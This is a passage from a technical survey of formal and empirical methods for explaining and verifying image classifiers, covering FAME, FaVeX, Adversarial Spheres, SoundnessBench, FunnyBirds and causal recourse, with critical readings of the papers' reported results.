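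FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, needs no testing order. It computes linear bounds on the margin between the predicted class and each other class, and uses them to calculate how much varying each feature could reduce that margin. It can free any set of features whose total reduction fits within the margin. At p with limit 0.6, the linear lower bound on f is 0.75. Varying x₁ can lower it by 0.55 and varying x₂ by 0.7, so FAME can free either feature but not both. Its greedy rule frees x₁, which lowers the bound less, and keeps x₂.

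The table compares FAME with VeriX+ on small networks. FAME was run without its optional exact step. The L∞ limit was 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for traffic signs.

| Network | VeriX+, features | VeriX+, seconds | FAME, features | FAME, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
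| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three, so the paper's claim that its explanations are "consistently" smaller is slightly overstated. FAME's explanations may not be minimal, but they can still be smaller than VeriX+'s minimal ones, because a poor testing order can produce a large minimal explanation.

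Boumazouza and colleagues also tested FAME on a CIFAR-10 residual network with an L∞ limit of 2/255, where the exact VeriX+ pipeline ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed fewer than 6 of the 1,024 pixels on average, because bounds that let every pixel vary are loose in a deep network. FAME tightens the bounds by assuming that only a few more pixels vary at once, frees at most that many, and repeats. The repeated rounds freed 476 pixels on average and took about 32 minutes per image. The paper reports an average of only 241 for the full pipeline, which adds a final test of each remaining pixel. The extra tests cannot reduce the number of freed pixels, so the two averages probably cover different images.

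### When the verifier runs out of time

On larger networks, most queries about single pixels end in a timeout. FaVeX, the algorithm of De Palma and colleagues, therefore sorts features into three groups:

- **Invariant:** the verifier proved that the label stays the same when this feature varies together with the other invariant ones.
- **Counterfactual:** the verifier found an input with another label.
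- **Unknown:** the verifier ran out of time.

The explanation consists of the counterfactual features and the unknown features, which are those whose queries timed out. The ordinary algorithm permanently fixes a feature after a timeout, whereas FaVeX lets unknown features vary in later queries. This enlarges the search region, making it easier to find inputs with another label.

De Palma and colleagues show this on a small tumour classifier with nine features. The ordinary algorithm frees features 1 to 5 and 8, finds a label change for 6, and times out on 7 and 9. This gives the explanation {6, 7, 9}, in which only feature 6 is confirmed. FaVeX marks 7 as unknown and lets it vary, then finds label changes for both 8 and 9, so its explanation is {6, 7, 8, 9}, with only feature 7 unresolved.

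The result is still sufficient, but a counterfactual feature may flip the label only when an unknown feature changes too. Under the paper's definition, an explanation cannot list a feature that the verifier could prove free alongside the invariant ones. Feature 8 breaks this rule, since the ordinary run had freed it together with features 1 to 5. If changing the unknown features together could not flip the label, the counterfactual features would be a minimal explanation on their own, but the verifier has not proved that.

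The next table gives averages for two convolutional networks, with a 60-second limit per query. On CIFAR-10, CNN-3 has about 25,000 ReLUs and CNN-7 has about 230,000. The averages cover ten images for CNN-3 and only three for CNN-7.

| Network and dataset | L∞ limit | Ordinary explanation | Minutes | FaVeX: counterfactual + unknown | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 0.25 | 248 | 45 | 160 + 94 | 10 |
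| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 150 | 210 + 252 | 19 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 0.25 | 452 | 239 | 207 + 249 | 74 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 425 | 467 + 266 | 109 |

The ordinary runs found no label changes, so they kept every feature because of a timeout. FaVeX's explanations are slightly larger, but they took far less time to compute, and around half or more of their features come with a witness. Much of the speedup on MNIST comes from an attack that needs less computation because it starts from the input that came closest to changing the label in the previous query and varies only the newly freed feature.

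De Palma and colleagues say the computation takes about an hour per image on their largest networks, but the measured averages are 1.2 and 1.8 hours. These networks were trained to be easy to verify. Ordinary networks of that size would probably take longer or leave more features unknown.

### Size, limits and unrealistic inputs

A list of 457 pixels, or 58% of an MNIST image, is too long to take in. De Palma and colleagues themselves call one ordinary explanation "too large to be meaningful". They recommend looking at the counterfactual pixels, and show an image in which these pixels suggest how the digit could turn into another. This helps, but for CNN-7 the counterfactual pixels still cover about a quarter of the image on average.

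Another reply is to weaken the guarantee. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) studies sets of features that, when fixed, keep the label with at least a chosen probability. An exact explanation over the whole domain of the example network has to fix both features. But if x₂ stays at 0.75 and x₁ is uniformly random, the label is A with probability 75%, so {x₂} is enough for a threshold of 70%. This explanation is shorter, but a quarter of the inputs it covers get a different label. Huang and Marques-Silva doubt that such methods will scale to deep networks, because the probabilities are hard to compute.

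The sizes of explanations are comparable only at the same limit. A set that is sufficient at one limit is also sufficient at every smaller one, so the smallest explanation stays the same size or grows as the limit rises. (An appendix to the FAME paper mistakenly states the reverse.) A small enough limit gives an empty explanation, so small size alone does not make an explanation good.

An explanation depends on the chosen limit, but without a limit it can include too many features to be useful. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a three-feature classifier for which an explanation over all inputs has to fix every feature, while fixing the first is enough if the total change is at most 1. A stated limit also makes "local explanation" precise, which saliency maps usually leave vague. However, someone has to choose the limit, and a single explanation does not show how that choice affected the result.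 A table like the one for p shows this for a small network, but for CNN-7 each additional limit would take another hour or more.

One explanation does not show whether testing the features in a different order would have produced another. A program can use the duality to list all the explanations. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a feature appears in some minimal explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive set. The number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features, so complete lists are practical only for small problems.

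The free features also vary independently, so the box includes inputs that no camera or applicant would produce. The explanation is still sufficient, since a proof that covers every input in the box covers the realistic ones too. But it may not be minimal for realistic inputs, because a feature may stay in the explanation only because of an impossible input. If x₂ never exceeded 1.3 in real data, fixing x₁ would also guarantee label A at limit 0.7, but a verifier that searches the whole box rejects that explanation because of inputs with x₂ between 1.375 and 1.45.

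Discrete features raise the same problem. Boumazouza and colleagues note that their bounds cannot represent a feature that may be 1 or 4 but nothing in between, so the bounds have to include the whole interval from 1 to 4. Giving the verifier extra constraints on which inputs are possible can make explanations shorter, but the guarantee then depends on those constraints being correct. The proof also does not cover realistic changes that fall outside the box, such as brighter lighting that shifts every pixel by more than the limit.

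## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Suppose every X-ray with a tumour in a network's training data also has a small cross at the bottom of the image. The network probably learned to look for the cross, so a saliency map that highlights it instead of the tumour would be correct, even though a doctor would reject the map. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show why human judgment cannot settle whether a map correctly shows what the network relies on.

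A single run of a network on ordinary data rarely shows what the network computes, such as which features its output depends on. People can supply the correct labels only for the inputs they look at. Researchers therefore build artificial cases in which they know what the network computes, what the correct label is, or both.

Tests give wrong verdicts when they confuse the importance of features in the process that generated the data with their importance to the network. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a small network trained on synthetic data, where the data generator set the importance of each feature. The network's decision regions did not match those importances, so an explanation that described the network correctly would have scored badly.

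### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, created the Adversarial Spheres dataset by drawing points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Each point's correct label is the sphere it lies on, so a formula gives the label for every input.

"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lay on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The paper then attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point after every step so that it stays on its sphere. The attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

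Staying on the sphere keeps the true label unchanged. The boundary with the widest margin runs halfway between the spheres, at radius 1.15, 0.15 from each. An ordinary attack with an L2 limit of 0.18 could cross it and change a perfect classifier's prediction without revealing any error.

Two-dimensional slices gave very different impressions of the network. Its boundary was close to the ideal circle on a random slice, but the network mislabelled the whole outer circle on a slice through two of the worst errors.

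A simpler network, which squares its hidden units' sums instead of applying a ReLU, allows an exact analysis. After a rotation of the input, its output is

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

and a positive value means "outer sphere". The boundary is an ellipsoid, and the network is perfect exactly when every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.592 and 1.

In two dimensions, coefficients of 1.2 and 0.4 would give the wrong label at (1, 0), where the output is 0.2, but the right one at (0.71, 0.71), where it is about −0.2. A random point in 500 dimensions is spread over so many axes that the average coefficient nearly always decides its label. After training on a million points, the network had 325 of its 500 coefficients outside the correct range, yet it again made no errors on 20 million random points. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. Each wrong coefficient still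 causes an error where its axis meets one of the spheres, so these misclassified points can be found without a search.

They also proved that for any classifier that mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n in n dimensions. The distance is greatest when the errors form a single cap around one pole. Even then it is small, because in high dimensions most of the sphere lies near the equator and even a small cap reaches almost that far. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10, and a rate of one in 10 million limits it to about 0.23. The ReLU network's errors, at 0.18, are therefore somewhat closer than the theorem requires.

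The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, so it does not show that adversarial examples are unavoidable. With unlimited training data, the squaring network learned correct values for all 500 coefficients. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another nearly perfect and robust classifier, which uses the fact that random points on the inner sphere are closer together than those on the outer one.

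The spheres can also replace human labellers in tests of excessive invariance. Jacobsen studied a classifier that ignores some coordinates. Changing only those coordinates can move a point to the other sphere without changing the classifier's output.

### Violations hidden from attacks

If one verifier proves a property that no other tool can prove or refute, nobody knows whether to believe the result. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported that every property in a vision transformer benchmark was proved, but these results later turned out to be unsound.

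In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with planted violations. The inputs are random lists of 10 to 75 numbers with random labels, so the only truth in this test is what the network computes. For half the inputs, they chose a point near a corner of the surrounding L∞ box and trained the network to mislabel it by a small margin. At the same time, they trained the network to correctly label the points that PGD found in the box, including those from the previous 300 rounds of training.

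They then attacked each box with AutoAttack and with PGD from 1,000 random starts, and kept only the planted violations in boxes where neither attack succeeded. This left 206 violations in 26 networks. Because the team trained these networks against PGD, the cases do not show how often strong attacks miss violations in ordinary networks.

The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages. PyRAT and Marabou 2024 do not support the transformers, so they were tested on only 186 violations.

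| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou 2023 | 29 | tanh, transformers |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 | none |

An average-pooling layer slides a window over the image and averages the values inside it. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use a library that treated the window as always moving by its own width, but in these networks it did not. Comparing the two tools would not have exposed this shared bug. The library's developers have since fixed it. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown.

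A score of zero is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. On the tanh networks, every tool except Marabou 2023 also failed to prove anything about the inputs without planted violations, so their zeros there are uninformative. Zhou and colleagues also inserted bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. On four networks, the first false proof appeared only when the tool skipped 38% to 45% of the new cases after each split. They present this as evidence that the benchmark works, but it also means a bug that skips a third of the cases could go unnoticed.

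The verification competition now includes a version of the benchmark, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed. Kaulen and colleagues note that every instance in the 2025 version has a violation, so a "holds" answer probably indicates a bug. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 version adds a residual network.

### Attacks confined to one part of an image

An attack can also create a known answer for testing saliency maps. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) divided 112 of their own photographs into regions. They ran a repeated FGSM attack that could change pixels in only one region, until the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 labelled the photograph "wolf spider". This produced 608 images in which the altered region must have caused the change of label.

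They compared plain gradients, guided backpropagation and LIME. LIME divides an image into patches, runs the network on many altered copies of the image and fits a simple linear model to score each patch. For each image, they ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 3 by how well the highest-scoring pixels overlapped the altered region. The average rank was 1.36 for LIME, 2.06 for guided backpropagation and 2.58 for plain gradients.

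LIME had an advantage because it selects whole patches, and the attacks also altered whole patches. Its lead may partly reflect the shape of its maps, much as compact masks have an advantage in ROAR. The known answer is also incomplete, because the altered pixels explain why the label changed but, as Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge, other pixels also contribute to the score for "wolf spider".

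A good result is evidence only about the map of the attacked image. In the example network, an attack that starts at p and may change only x₂ can reach (0.5, 1.45), which the network labels B. The gradient map at that point correctly ranks x₂ first, although the map at p gives x₂ no weight.

Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol for text, in which Bastings and colleagues plant certain words as shortcuts in the training data. They check that the trained model uses these words before testing whether saliency methods rank them highly, because a word can predict the label without the model relying on it.

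### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can render the same bird without its beak instead of covering the beak with a grey patch. Half the training images had parts removed at random, so the network was trained on such birds. This avoids the main weakness of ordinary deletion tests, which is that the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on.

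One score relies on how the species were designed. If a beak and a tail together identify a species, a network that recognises it must use those two parts or another sufficient set, and a complete map should highlight one such set. The correctness score instead relies on measurements of the network. Each part is removed in turn, and the parts are ranked by how far the logit falls. This ranking is then compared with the map's ranking. The score is ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation, so 0.5 means no correlation on average.

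| Correctness score | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| RISE (masks random areas) | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The score of 0.59 for integrated gradients on ResNet-50 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18. The same maps scored 0.86 for completeness, so they usually found the relevant parts but ranked them poorly. The completeness scores are also somewhat inflated. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the protocol tries many thresholds for calling a part important and keeps the one with the best trade-off, whereas someone reading a map doesn't have the best threshold chosen for them.

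The test may cause part of the poor ranking. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes the network handles each part separately. If a bird's tail and wings are each enough to identify it, the test makes both look unimportant. Redundant pixels cause the same problem in ROAR.

Newer methods have improved the scores only slightly. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) build maps from named visual concepts and report the highest correctness of six methods on ResNet-50, at 0.64 against 0.61 for the runner-up. But they gave ConEx the five bird parts as its concepts, which is a considerable advantage. They also report a contrastivity score (how well a map distinguishes between classes) of 0.68 for Grad-CAM, while Hesse and colleagues reported 0.78 for the same architecture. Since the two papers differ by 0.10 on the same method, ConEx's lead of 0.03 means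 little.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested the scores that researchers use to evaluate saliency maps. They placed six kinds of shapes on busy backgrounds, used the same range of backgrounds for every class, and treated the shape's own pixels as the correct map. Average Drop, a popular score that measures how much confidence falls when the image is masked by the map, agreed least with the correct maps. An almost uniformly grey map can do well on it. A new score that combines ROAD with two other measures agreed best.

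They infer from the networks' accuracy of about 99% that the networks rely on the whole shape. High accuracy doesn't show this, since a network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a map that showed only that corner would then be faithful but score badly. They also count any weight on the background as an error. But a network may need nearby background pixels to find a shape's edge, just as the model x₁ − x₂ subtracts pure noise to clean up a signal. The maps they treat as correct therefore show what the label ought to depend on, and only approximately what the networks use.

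### Counterfactuals and the real outcome

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that no clear guidelines exist for judging counterfactuals by a single measure, beyond checking that the label changes. Researchers who know the process that generated the data can also check whether the suggested change would alter the real outcome.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that uses a model to predict whether visitors have Covid. Taking cough drops may change the prediction but does not cure the infection. They call a changed prediction "acceptance" and a changed outcome "improvement".

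To measure both acceptance and improvement, they use a structural causal model, a set of equations that states how each variable depends on its causes. A program makes the recommended change in the equations and computes the new prediction and outcome. On synthetic and partly synthetic data, their method led to both acceptance and improvement, while existing methods aimed only at acceptance. The result depends on knowing the correct causal relationships, which are rarely known outside such tests.

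The example network shows why examining a network is not enough to tell whether a counterfactual gives good advice. Suppose label B means "low risk of infection", and a counterfactual tells someone at p to raise x₂ by 0.625. If x₂ is a dose of vaccine, this may reduce the real risk. If x₂ is a dose of cough medicine, it only hides a symptom. The network and the counterfactual are identical in both cases. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) states formally that a prediction is always an effect of the inputs, whereas the true outcome may be one of their causes.

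König and colleagues argue that people need an explanation that is faithful to the model to contest a decision, and advice that fits the real process to get a better result.

When an image's underlying variables are known, researchers can check which of them a counterfactual changed. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, warn that even a realistic image with a new label can be an adversarial example, because a network's output also has small irregularities among realistic images. They therefore include synthetic data with known underlying variables in their evaluation.

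Hesse and colleagues tested a method that compares two birds by swapping pieces of the network's internal features until the label changes. Even when the birds had the same pose and differed in only one part, an average of 1.65 swaps per pair involved unrelated parts. These swaps make no sense to a person, but the method selected them because they moved the network's prediction toward the other label. The fault may therefore lie in the network rather than the method, and this test cannot distinguish the two.

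### Whether the results carry over

The argument that test results carry over to real networks is strongest for verifiers. The pooling bug was in a library that people also use on real networks, and it did not depend on the weights. Zhou and colleagues compare their benchmark to fuzzing, which tests software with simple, specially constructed inputs. They kept the networks small because verifiers often time out on large ones before a bug can appear, so the benchmark cannot reveal faults that arise only in large networks.

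For saliency maps, the evidence is mixed. Hesse and colleagues found that their results hardly changed when they used more realistic backgrounds and textures. Their conclusion about ProtoPNet, a network that explains its decisions by pointing to similar training images, also matched that of an earlier human study. But even within FunnyBirds, the ranking of methods changes from one network to another. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) compared two versions of integrated gradients, and the one that did better on FunnyBirds did worse on ImageNet. The bird parts are also fairly small, which may put coarse methods such as Grad-CAM at a disadvantage they would not have on larger objects.

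The theorem about spheres carries over least well. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains about 1% of MNIST images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The error rate alone therefore does not require MNIST errors to be so close, and adversarial training has moved them farther away without reducing the error rate. As with the spheres, though, a classifier can be correct on millions of test inputs and still have errors close to almost every input.

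Failures on these tests generally generalize better than successes. One false proof is enough to show that a verifier is unsound, and if a saliency method misses the important parts of a simple bird, we need a good reason to trust it on photographs. A high score shows only that the method can work under the test's conditions. For this reason, Hesse and colleagues recommend using FunnyBirds alongside benchmarks on natural images.
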